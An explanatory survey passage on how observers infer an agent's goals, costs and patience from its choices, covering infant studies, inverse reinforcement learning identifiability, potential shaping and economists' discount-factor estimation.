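Liu and colleagues used three kinds of obstacle because a jump over a higher barrier is also longer and faster. The ramps removed the differences in distance and speed, and the gaps removed the differences in height. The effects were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, but were in the same direction for all three obstacles, which makes it unlikely that the babies were responding to a single visual feature of the movement.

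The danger an agent accepts to reach a goal can also show how much it wants that goal, even when the action takes no extra effort. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, repeated the design with trenches of equal width and different depths. Every jump looked the same, but a fall into a deeper trench would have been worse. Thirty-two 13-month-olds looked longer when the agent chose the character for which it had risked less. Ten-month-olds did not show this pattern consistently, perhaps because they had little experience of walking and falling.

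Babies may be better at inferring how much an agent values something from the effort it makes than at using effort to predict what it will choose. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) showed ten-month-olds an agent that jumped over a low wall to get one banana and a high wall to get another. When both bananas were available, the babies did not reliably expect the agent to choose the one behind the low wall. They also did not expect an agent that liked bananas to choose three over one. Schlingloff and colleagues suggest that babies this young may not compare an agent's options. But they also note that the babies may have inferred that the banana behind the high wall was especially good, the same kind of inference Liu and colleagues had found.

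Older babies gave a slightly clearer result. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, tracked the eyes of 48 babies aged 14 to 16 months as an agent set off towards two identical balls. Of the babies' looks at the balls, 61% went to the nearer one, which was reliably above chance. When the balls were removed, 54% of their looks at two doors went to the nearer door, which was not reliably above chance. But comparing the two conditions directly gave no evidence of a difference, so the support for the theory is weak.

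### Discomfort as a cost

Adults also recognise social costs. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, consider two people who share a burrito. They can walk away without eating, fetch a knife and divide it, or take bites from the same end. Biting saves effort, but colleagues would find it more uncomfortable than a couple would. Chen and colleagues therefore add a term for discomfort to the cost:

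cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk here means how far an action exposes two people to each other, for example by passing on saliva or revealing a secret. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate, and γ determines how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The full model treats the pair as a single agent with a softmax choice rule and this utility:

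U = w₁ × desire × goal satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × discomfort

Goal satisfaction measures how far the action gets them what they want, and the three weights put everything on one scale.

Suppose the weights and γ are all 1, biting has a risk of 3, and the pair choose without error. Biting then causes a discomfort of 2.4 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2, and 0.3 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. If the colleagues bite from the same burrito, it must be worth at least 2.4 to them, and the effort of fetching a knife must also be at least 2.4. For the couple, both lower bounds are only 0.3. An observer who knows the other values can infer the relationship from the choice. If fetching a knife would have taken an effort of 1.5, a pair who bite must have an intimacy of at least 0.5. If it would have taken an effort of 4 and they are very hungry, they might bite at any level of intimacy,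 so the observer learns nothing about their relationship.

Chen and colleagues tested the model in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 adults in the United States. Participants read short stories about two people and rated their beliefs before and after learning what the pair did. The stories involved food, sharing a hairbrush, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries.

| Stories | Known from the story | Inferred from the action | Participants | Correlation with the model |
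|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Relationship | Desire, and in one experiment also effort | 718 | 0.991 |
| Food | Desire | Relationship, and in one experiment also effort | 359 | 0.987 |
| Other | Relationship or desire | The other of the two, and effort | 477 | 0.988 |

These correlations are close to the highest that the noise in the ratings allows. When Chen and colleagues applied the weights from the food experiments to the other stories, the correlation was still 0.977.

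They compared the full model with two simpler ones. A model without discomfort wrongly predicted that people would infer almost the same desire whatever the relationship. It also could not infer relationships, because it had no term for them. The comparison with a model that had only discomfort is more informative. That model correctly predicted that people would take biting from the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but it failed to predict that they would do so less when the pair were very hungry or had no knife nearby.

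The correlations are for averages over many stories and participants, so they hide much of the variation between individual judgements. Chen and colleagues also adjusted how the model weighs alternative actions after looking at its errors. A language model supplied those alternatives and scored each action for effort, risk and goal satisfaction. This let the researchers use everyday stories instead of fixed menus, but it made the predictions depend on a guess about what the pair could have done instead. Since the characters are fictional, the experiments test how people interpret a sacrifice, but not whether they interpret it correctly.

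### Misjudged and enjoyed costs

Any error in the observer's estimate of a cost shifts the bound on the goal's worth by the same amount. If the observer thinks the wall costs Sally 8 when it costs her 1, he will conclude that the cookie is worth at least 8 to her, although her hop implies only that it is worth at least 1. An observer who mistakes the couple for colleagues will set the lower bound on the burrito's worth 2.1 too high. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people often make this mistake by assuming that other people's costs are like their own. People may then think someone is unwilling to help when helping would have been hard for her.

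The agent can also misjudge what it will give up or gain, and its choice depends on what it expected. Four-year-olds partly understand this. When two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit and one said "yuck", the children inferred that this puppet had not tried the fruit before.

Sometimes the effort an option takes is part of its appeal. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, point to mountain climbing and ultra-marathons, which people sometimes choose precisely because they take effort. If Sally enjoys hopping over walls, the hop is itself a reward, and she might hop over one to get a cookie she doesn't want. Inzlicht and colleagues add that effort can make the same outcome more rewarding, so a cookie from behind the wall may be worth more to Sally than one that somebody hands her. If so, an observer who uses the hop to predict what she would pay for a cookie in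 a shop will guess too high.

People usually assume that an agent values the outcome of an action and would rather avoid the effort, and they look for another explanation only when this one fails. An observer who suspects that Sally likes hopping can test this by opening a gate in the wall. If she still hops over the wall, he should stop treating the hop as effort she would rather avoid.

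## Telling means from ends

Sally's hop was one step away from the cookie. When a goal takes many steps, an observer can mistake the steps for the goal and still predict nearly everything the agent does. Suppose a trainee files dull paperwork for 99 days to earn a licence, which he collects on day 100. An observer who thinks the trainee likes dull paperwork will predict 99 of his 100 actions correctly. The mistake becomes clear if a shortcut appears, such as a one-hour test that earns the licence immediately, because the trainee takes the test when the observer expects him to keep filing.

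An observer who knows that he wants the licence can predict all 100 actions, but only if she also understands how the filing leads to it. Suppose she wrongly believes that he could miss a few days and still get the licence. If he wants the licence, she gives each day of filing a probability of 0.95 and collecting the licence on day 100 a probability of 0.99. If he likes paperwork, she gives each day of filing a probability of 0.99 and taking day 100 off to collect a licence only 0.05. The 99 days of filing favour a liking for paperwork by 59 to 1, while day 100 favours the licence by only 20 to 1, so she ends up preferring the wrong hypothesis by 3 to 1. If she suspects that her model contains small errors like this one, she should look most closely at the days on which the two hypotheses' predictions differ most.

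### Potential shaping

Sometimes there are no such days. Suppose a student can prepare for an exam in two evenings. Each evening costs her 1, the second one leads to a pass worth 5, and she can stop at any point for 0. She doesn't discount the future. Compare her with a student who cares nothing for the pass, but enjoys studying and hates to leave work half done:

| | Wants the pass | Hates to give up |
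|---|---|---|
| First evening of study | −1 | 2 |
| Second evening of study, including the pass | 4 | 1 |
| Not starting | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping halfway | 0 | −3 |

Halfway through, studying is worth 4 more than stopping for both students. Before the first evening, both expect a total of 3 from studying to the end and 0 from not starting. With η = 1, each student starts with probability 0.95 and, once she has started, finishes with probability 0.98. Each path also has the same total reward for both students (3 for finishing and −1 for stopping halfway), so a method that compares whole paths can't tell them apart either. Watching them prepare for more exams wouldn't show the observer which one wants to pass.

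The rewards on the right come from those on the left by adding 3 to any step that makes the student half prepared and subtracting 3 from any step that takes her out of that state. This is an example of potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a potential function Φ, which gives a number to each state and is 0 wherever the task ends. If action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is:

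R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the students, and the potential Φ is 3 for being half prepared and 0 otherwise. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering. The total for a path therefore changes only by the potential of the state where it began, which the agent can't affect. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the value of every action in a state falls by the same amount, Φ(s). Neither the best action nor the softmax probabilities change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Apart from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards of individual steps that is guaranteed to do so.

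Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves. They consider an agent that follows the softmax rule and allows for its own later randomness, as in the economists' models. An observer who knows the agent's policy in one environment can pick any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce those values and explain the policy perfectly. The students have two choices with two options each, so there are four rewards to find, but their behaviour supplies only two independent probabilities, which leaves two numbers free.

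Economists remove this freedom by fixing the reward for stopping. If abandoning a stripped chair were worth −2 to the woman instead of the assumed 0, the frequencies for the many chairs would mean that she enjoyed stripping, which would be worth 0.8 instead of −1. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such ambiguity matters little to someone who only wants to imitate an agent, but it matters a great deal for learning the agent's motives.

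### Changing the environment

Cao and colleagues also prove that a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If the rewards are the same in both environments but the agent's actions have sufficiently different consequences, the two policies together determine the rewards up to a constant.

Suppose the university sometimes announces that the students' course will end after the first evening, with no exam and nothing left to finish. Whether a student studies that evening then depends only on what the evening itself is worth to her. The student who wants the pass studies with probability 0.27, and the one who hates to give up with probability 0.88. From the 0.27, an observer can calculate log odds of −1, which is the first evening's reward for the student who wants the pass. In an ordinary week, her log odds of starting are 3.02, so being half prepared must be worth 4.02 to her. Once half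 prepared, she also prefers studying to stopping by 4. The only rewards that fit both facts are 4 for the second evening and 0 for stopping halfway.

Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy, their program found incorrect rewards that reproduced the agent's behaviour almost exactly. When they added the policy of a much less patient agent with the same rewards, the program recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Changing the agent's patience works like changing its environment here, because it alters the weight the agent gives to later rewards.

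The 4 for the second evening still doesn't separate the reward for the work from the reward for the pass. Cao and colleagues assume that a reward depends only on the state and the action. According to Skalse and colleagues, if it can also depend on what happens next, softmax choices reveal only an action's average reward over its possible results, and nothing about results that can't occur. Since the second evening always leads to a pass, the 4 could be −1 for the work and 5 for the pass, or she could love the work and get all 4 from it. To tell which, the observer has to see what she does when the second evening doesn't lead to a pass. He can't rely on his inferred rewards in that case, because Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, a reward function that fits the old choices perfectly can imply any rewards at all for the new ones.

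A short cut can also test whether studying is a means or an end. Suppose a student can get the pass at once by handing in last year's coursework. If she wants the pass, this is worth 5 to her, compared with 3 for studying and 0 for doing neither, and with η = 1 she takes it with probability 0.88. If she studies because she likes it and hates to give up, handing in the coursework is worth 0, and the probability is 0.05. Seeing her take the short cut once would multiply the odds that she wants the pass by 19.

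Algorithms can mistake the route for the goal in the same way. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that inferred rewards from behaviour in a maze and then moved the walls. When the inferred rewards could depend on actions as well as places, a new agent took the old path, which a wall now blocked. With rewards for places only, the agent consistently reached the goal. This restriction worked because the task was to reach a place, but it would misrepresent someone who values an action for its own sake, such as jumping over walls for fun.

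Some differences in what an agent values don't affect its choices, even when the environment changes. Suppose a student wants to pass, but also feels 3 units of pride when she becomes half prepared and loses them when she leaves that state, by whatever route. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats a reward function with this kind of addition as equivalent to the original, even when the transition probabilities change. The student will take every short cut that she would have taken without the pride. An observer can therefore predict all her choices without knowing about the pride, but he can't learn from them whether she enjoys the first evening.

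### Which environments to watch

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test, computed from transition probabilities and discount factors, of whether two environments are enough to identify an agent's goal. But it assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy in each environment perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case that passes the test but can still mislead an observer with limited data. An agent wants to be in one of two states, but its actions have no effect on where it goes next in one environment and almost none in the other. It therefore acts nearly at random in both, and the opposite goal explains its behaviour almost as well. An agent given the resulting wrong reward tends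 to leave the good state when it can choose whether to stay. To avoid this error, the observer needs environments in which the agent's choices have clearly different consequences.

It helps if the observer can choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if an observer can put the agent in any environment, the number of environments needed to infer its goals grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Real observers have a limited selection and must spend resources on each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces an algorithm that picks the environment likely to reveal most about what is still uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that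 took 100 when the observer went through the mazes in turn.

The algorithm often picked mazes that the agent couldn't solve. With every goal walled off, the agent wandered at random, which showed that it didn't prefer any of the squares it could reach. In a solvable maze it would have crossed some of those squares on its way to a goal, and an observer might have thought it liked them. But Villin and colleagues show that no number of demonstrations will reveal a part of the reward that none of the available environments tests.

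### Long records and snapshots

Most observers can't rearrange an agent's surroundings, but they can watch one agent for longer. Economists use the term "panel data" for repeated observations of the same people and "repeated cross-sections" for observations of different people at each date. Websites produce plenty of repeated cross-sections because they record many people briefly.

Suppose an observer visits an office with 100 trainees, each at a different stage of the 100 days. She sees 99 of them filing and one collecting a licence. She would see the same thing whether all 100 wanted licences or 99 liked filing and only one had come for a licence. If she follows a single trainee for all 100 days, she sees him stop filing when he gets the licence he came for.

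Even a long record of someone's choices can leave out the goal they serve. A website may log every evening that a student spends reading course notes, but not the exam she takes in a hall or the job she gets afterwards. An observer with only that log may conclude that she reads the notes for pleasure. A longer record doesn't help if nothing in her situation changes, because rewards that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same choices. A long record is useful partly because it is more likely to include a cancelled exam or a short cut, after which the observer can see whether she still reads the notes.

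### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) that a utility function doesn't distinguish what people value as a means from what they value as an end. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. Her utility function can show that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An algorithm that observes her getting the injection might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

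He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome o from its intrinsic value r(o) and the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of Impact(o, x)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause, so if vaccinated people also wash their hands more often, that shouldn't count in the vaccine's favour. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and its absence 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The vaccine's impact is −1 − (−4) = 3. If she has no feelings about vaccination in itself, being vaccinated is worth 3 to her. If she believed she was already immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

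His criticism of utility functions is right, but it applies less to IRL than he suggests. In a Markov decision process that includes catching flu, the difference in value between getting the vaccine and skipping it is also 3, and all of this can come from the reward assigned to flu. But other reward functions fit equally well. His formula has the same problem, because an observer who knows only that being vaccinated is worth 3 to Miriam can't tell how much of the 3 is r(o) and how much is impact.

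The formula is more useful for predicting values that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because people generally value their health and a scorpion threatens it. By the same reasoning, an AI system could infer that people want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened. He concludes that human values are much more predictable than many AI researchers assume. Inferring means from ends in this way seems safer than inferring ends from means. Miriam might have got the vaccine because her employer required it, in which case an observer could learn little from her choice about how much she minds having the flu.

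A false belief can mislead the observer in both directions, as with Sam and her wasabi. If the vaccine is useless this year but Miriam doesn't know it, an observer who uses the true probabilities gets an impact of 0 and may conclude that she likes injections. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The formula describes this smoker correctly, but an AI system that relied on it would still have to decide whether to help him smoke, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that question open. If an observer tells the smoker the truth and he quits, he probably valued smoking because of the false belief. If he continues, he may value it for itself or be addicted.

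Means can also become ends. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. After some years he may enjoy exercise for its own sake. An observer who still assumes he values exercise only for his health would then wrongly expect him to stop if a pill offered the same benefit. The formula can represent the change as a rise in r(o), but it can't predict that rise from his other values.

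Something similar happens in machines. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game and notes that on most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants keys behaves almost the same as one that wants only chests. On most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the two can be told apart because the agent that wants keys makes long detours for them.

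An agent may also take a detour by mistake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The key clearly attracted it, but it could have either acquired the goal of getting keys or misjudged what it needed to reach the square. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone often can't separate an agent's goals from the limits of its abilities, so they also examined the model's internal activations for signs of how it represented the grid and what it planned to do.

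## How much weight the agent gives to the future

An observer who knows that a student wants a good grade still has to find out how much next week's grade matters to her tonight. If she studies tonight, she may be patient and willing to put up with work she hates, or impatient and studying only because she slightly likes it. The problem is hard even if her time preferences are stable, meaning that she always applies the same discount factor to every period of delay.

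Suppose that studying tonight guarantees a grade worth 10 one period later, and that going out means no grade and is worth 0. She studies 73% of the time. By the softmax rule with η = 1, studying must have a value of about 1, so:

reward for studying tonight + discount factor × 10 = 1

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. Three of them make different predictions if the grade's worth changes while the work stays the same:

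| Reward for studying tonight | Discount factor | Value of studying, grade worth 10 | Grade worth 20 | Grade worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | −0.8 |
| −4 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the grade's worth soon shows whether she cares about the future at all, but it doesn't separate the first two students well, because one would go out about once in 22,000 evenings and the other about once in 400. The observer learns more by lowering the grade's worth slightly, from 10 to 8. The three students then study with probabilities of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.73, and about fifty evenings would usually be enough to tell them apart. The discount factor is the change in the log odds of studying divided by the change in the grade's worth. For the second student, this is (0 − 1)/(8 − 10) = 0.5.

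This calculation only works if the observer knows what the grade is worth to her. A student with a discount factor of 0.45 who values the grade at 20 would behave exactly like one with a discount factor of 0.9 who values it at 10. They would still behave alike if the exam counted for twice as much or a fifth less.

### Why any discount factor can fit

The three pairs are an instance of a general result. Whatever discount factor the observer assumes, some reward function reproduces the agent's choice probabilities exactly. John Rust proved this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved another version in 2002. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves it by backward induction for problems with a last period. In that proof, the observer knows the transition probabilities and how often the agent makes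 each choice in each state and period, and sets the reward of one action to 0.

The rewards of −1, −1 and 4 for the woman who restores old chairs came from this kind of backward calculation, with a discount factor of 0.9 and giving up worth 0. The log odds for sanding, 2.62, equal its reward plus the discount factor times 4.02, the value of reaching the last evening. The observer can therefore solve for the reward under any discount factor he assumes. He can do the same for stripping, where the log odds are 1.42 and reaching the next evening is worth 2.69. With more evenings, he would repeat the step back to the first. A different discount factor would change the rewards for stripping and sanding, but not the reward for varnishing, because nothing follows it.

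| Assumed discount factor | Reward for stripping | Reward for sanding | Reward for varnishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1 | 4.00 |

Every row predicts her behaviour perfectly. Watching her restore more chairs would make the estimates of the three probabilities more precise, but three probabilities still can't determine four unknowns. This ambiguity is in addition to the one from potential shaping, which the observer has already removed by fixing the reward for giving up.

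Economists often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2019) object that this choice often has no economic justification, since estimates of people's discount factors vary widely between populations and kinds of decision.

### Changing the future but not the present

Experimenters usually measure patience by varying a later payoff while keeping the present one fixed, as with the student's grade. Observers who can't run experiments look for situations where this happens anyway. They then have to assume that the agent's immediate reward is the same in two cases with different future consequences. This assumption is an exclusion restriction.

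If the observer of the chairs assumes that stripping and sanding are equally unpleasant, only one discount factor fits. The log odds differ by 1.20 between the two evenings and the value of reaching the next evening differs by 1.33, so the discount factor is 1.20/1.33 = 0.9. But her choices don't confirm the assumption. If sanding were really worth −1.5 and stripping −1, the same calculation would give a discount factor of 0.62 and a reward of −0.38 for each task, which would be wrong but would still fit her choices perfectly.

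Abbring and Daljord discuss a 2015 study of Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance programme for older people. In the data, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510. They then paid the full cost until the total reached $5,726. Someone with no concern for the future would cut back only after passing $2,510. A more patient person who was close to that threshold late in the year would cut back earlier, because each purchase brought the higher price nearer. The exclusion restriction is that a given drug is worth the same to a patient now whatever she has already spent that year. This is fairly plausible, although someone who has spent a lot on drugs may be more ill.

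A study of petrol stations used a similar idea. Drivers collected points towards a reward and bought petrol more often as they got closer to it. If a tank of petrol is worth the same to drivers however many points they have, the increase is evidence of how much they discount the reward.

The last period can supply both the restriction and the value of the later payoff. For the second student, an evening of study is worth −4 in itself, and the result of a small test is worth 4. Her log odds of studying are −4 if there is no test, −2 if the result comes one period later, and 0 if it comes the same evening. The immediate result adds 4 and the delayed one adds 2, so her discount factor is 0.5. Abbring and Daljord prove that comparing choices in the last period with those in the one before leaves at most one possible discount factor, provided that the immediate rewards are the same in both periods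 and the later payoffs have a measurable effect. The observer has to follow the agent through the last period, which many data sets don't allow.

Some choices contain no information about an agent's patience. A firm that can enter and leave a market for free only has to consider whether it will make a profit this period, so a patient firm and an impatient one act alike. If entering is expensive, the firm also has to consider whether it will still want to be in the market later, so its choices depend on its discount factor.

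### When more than one discount factor fits

Many economists had assumed that one exclusion restriction was enough to identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that this is not generally true. Suppose that an agent chooses between action 1 and action 0, whose reward is always 0, and that the observer knows that action 1 has the same immediate reward in states x₁ and x₂. The difference in the log odds of action 1 between the two states then comes only from the future:

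log odds in x₁ − log odds in x₂ = γ × D(γ)

D(γ) = [Q₁(x₁) − Q₀(x₁) − Q₁(x₂) + Q₀(x₂)] (I − γQ₀)⁻¹ m

Here γ is the discount factor and D(γ) is how much more action 1 improves the agent's prospects in x₁ than in x₂. Q₁(x₁) lists the probability of each next state after action 1 in x₁, Q₀ does the same for action 0 in every state, and m lists the negative log probability of action 0 in each state. The observer can measure everything except γ.

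The equation can have several solutions because γ appears twice. γ determines how much the agent cares about the next period and how much later periods add to the next period's value. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.50 in one state and 0.49 in the other, so the log odds differ by 0.04. A discount factor of 0.34 fits, because D is then about 0.12, but so does 0.95, because D is then about 0.04. The observer can't tell whether the agent cares little about a large difference in its prospects or a lot about a small one.

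Apart from values very close to 1, the equation can have only finitely many solutions, unless the future differences don't affect the choices at any discount factor. Some problems have just one. For the chairs, giving up ends the problem, so D doesn't depend on γ and the equation is a straight line. The equation is also a straight line in Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses, because a new engine makes the old one's mileage irrelevant. But the observer would have to find two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord doubt that this is realistic.

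A second exclusion restriction usually helps. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. However, very small errors in the data can hide the shared value. When Abbring and Daljord changed the choice probabilities so slightly that they stayed the same to two decimal places, the first restriction gave 0.16 and 0.91, and the second gave 0.25 and 0.68. A method that allowed for sampling error accepted every value from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. An observer with these data should report both ranges and check whether his predictions differ between them. He should not average the ranges, because the data rule out the result, about 0.5.

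Sometimes no discount factor fits, which means that at least one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. If the agent in the first example had taken action 1 in the second state with probability 0.48 instead of 0.49, the equation would have had no solution. But finding a discount factor that fits doesn't prove the assumptions right, because a false restriction can fit perfectly, as in the chairs example.

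The estimate also depends on other assumptions. Researchers often specify a formula for the rewards, for instance that running costs rise linearly with mileage. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) points out that it is then unclear how much of the estimated discount factor comes from the exclusion restriction and how much from the formula. Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating the discount factor from the equation above first, and the rewards afterwards. This method still relies on the softmax rule to turn frequencies into values. They cite a proof by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang that if the observer assumes almost nothing about the private shocks behind the agent's choices, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits again.

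The agent may not simply add up discounted rewards either. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, reanalysed the bus data with a model in which Zuercher could also care about how soon uncertainty was resolved. The model fitted better, and they rejected the hypothesis that he only added up discounted rewards. They also show that wrongly assuming an agent only adds up discounted rewards can bias other estimates, such as those of its attitude to risk.

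### Comparing agents with different horizons

An observer may be able to learn about patience by comparing several agents who want the same thing. Cao and colleagues recovered an agent's rewards by also using the choices of a less patient agent, but they knew both discount factors. If the observer doesn't know them, two agents may not be enough. Suppose that one student studies 73% of the time and another 27%, with the same rewards and a later grade worth 10. Including the discounted grade, the value of studying is 1 for the first student and −1 for the second, so their discount factors differ by 0.2. The factors could be 0.9 and 0.7 if the immediate reward for studying is −8, or 0.5 and 0.3 if it is −4. The observer can tell which student is more patient only by assuming that they like studying equally, and even then can't tell how patient either of them is.

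*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in longer tasks. The observer knows the transition probabilities and each agent's policy, and must infer one shared reward function and a separate discount factor for each agent. The work is motivated by cases like intensive care, where some doctors take patients off a ventilator sooner than others do, perhaps because they give more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition.

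They first tried extending Ng and Russell's linear programme by adding up the gaps in value between chosen and rejected actions over all the agents. In a small test problem, agents could go straight to a final state worth 10 or take one of two detours. A fairly reliable detour led through a state worth 6, and a riskier one led through a state worth 7. Going straight there is best with a discount factor below 0.43, the reliable detour is best between 0.43 and 0.88, and the risky one is best above that. For three agents who made these three choices, the programme returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. The second and third agents got the same discount factor although they behaved differently, because the total gap can be large even when some chosen and rejected actions are tied in value. The programme also assigned no reward to either detour state.

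Their first new algorithm avoids such ties. For each set of discount factors it tries, it finds the choices where some reward function can make an agent's action strictly better than the alternatives. It then looks for the rewards that maximize the smallest gap between those actions and their alternatives, again with a penalty on the size of the rewards. An outer search uses the results so far to decide which discount factors to try next.

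Extending the maximum causal entropy method caused a different problem. When the discount factor is known, researchers can find the rewards by maximising the discounted log probability of the observed choices. But the discount factor also determines how much each later choice counts towards that quantity, so when it is unknown, a wrong value can score better than the true one. The second new algorithm therefore searches for a set of discount factors for which the rewards it finds reproduce every agent's discounted feature counts.

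Yao and colleagues tested both algorithms on the detour problem and two grid worlds, with three agents in each. In one grid, the agents chose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In the other, they could risk falling off a cliff to get a reward sooner. Both algorithms put the agents in the right order of patience every time, but the values were often wrong. These are some of the second algorithm's results:

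| Problem | True discount factors | Inferred discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Detours | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

Yao and colleagues tested whether the inferred rewards were still useful by planning with them in 100 randomly altered versions of each problem. The average loss compared with planning for the true rewards was at most 4%, except for the second algorithm on the detours, where it was 21%, about the same as for the naive linear programme.

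A search in steps of 0.01 found that with three agents, only the true discount factors allowed any reward function to reproduce all the policies exactly. With two agents in the detour problem, every pair of different discount factors allowed this, and about 40% of the resulting reward functions led to a loss of more than half the achievable value in altered versions of the problem. Each extra agent helps because it adds many observed probabilities but only a few unknowns.

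In three small problems with exact policies, Yao and colleagues found that agents with different horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors, but they did not prove this in general. Rawat and Rust's summary, which presents it as a general result, is too strong. The second algorithm accepted policies that matched only approximately, and its errors show how much precision matters.

An agent can also neglect the future because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Discounting makes a distant reward count for less, whereas an agent with limited foresight may miss the reward or rely on a rough guess. The distinction matters because a reminder about an exam may help a student who had not thought about it, but not one who had thought about it and didn't care. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers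 one reward function together with the number of steps that people plan ahead, which can change with the situation. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. In episodes not used to fit the model, the action it rated most probable matched the person's actual choice 64.7% of the time for the pedestrians and 71.8% for the drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method without limited foresight. The new method mixes several policies, which can fit more patterns than a single policy, so the improvement is only moderate evidence that people planned in this way.

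### Which observations to look for

The observer should look for choices where the immediate reward stays the same but the later payoff varies, preferably for two unrelated reasons. Choices the agent makes between about a quarter and three quarters of the time are the most useful, since their frequencies change most when a value changes. The observer also needs to know how likely the agent thinks the payoff is. If a student gives next week's grade its full weight but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the exam will take place, an observer who thinks the exam is certain will infer that her discount factor is 0.5.

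The time an agent takes to decide may also help, because people tend to decide more slowly between options they value almost equally. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) estimated discount factors for 100 people with and without response times. Including response times raised the estimate for almost 90% of them, though generally not by much. The change alone doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

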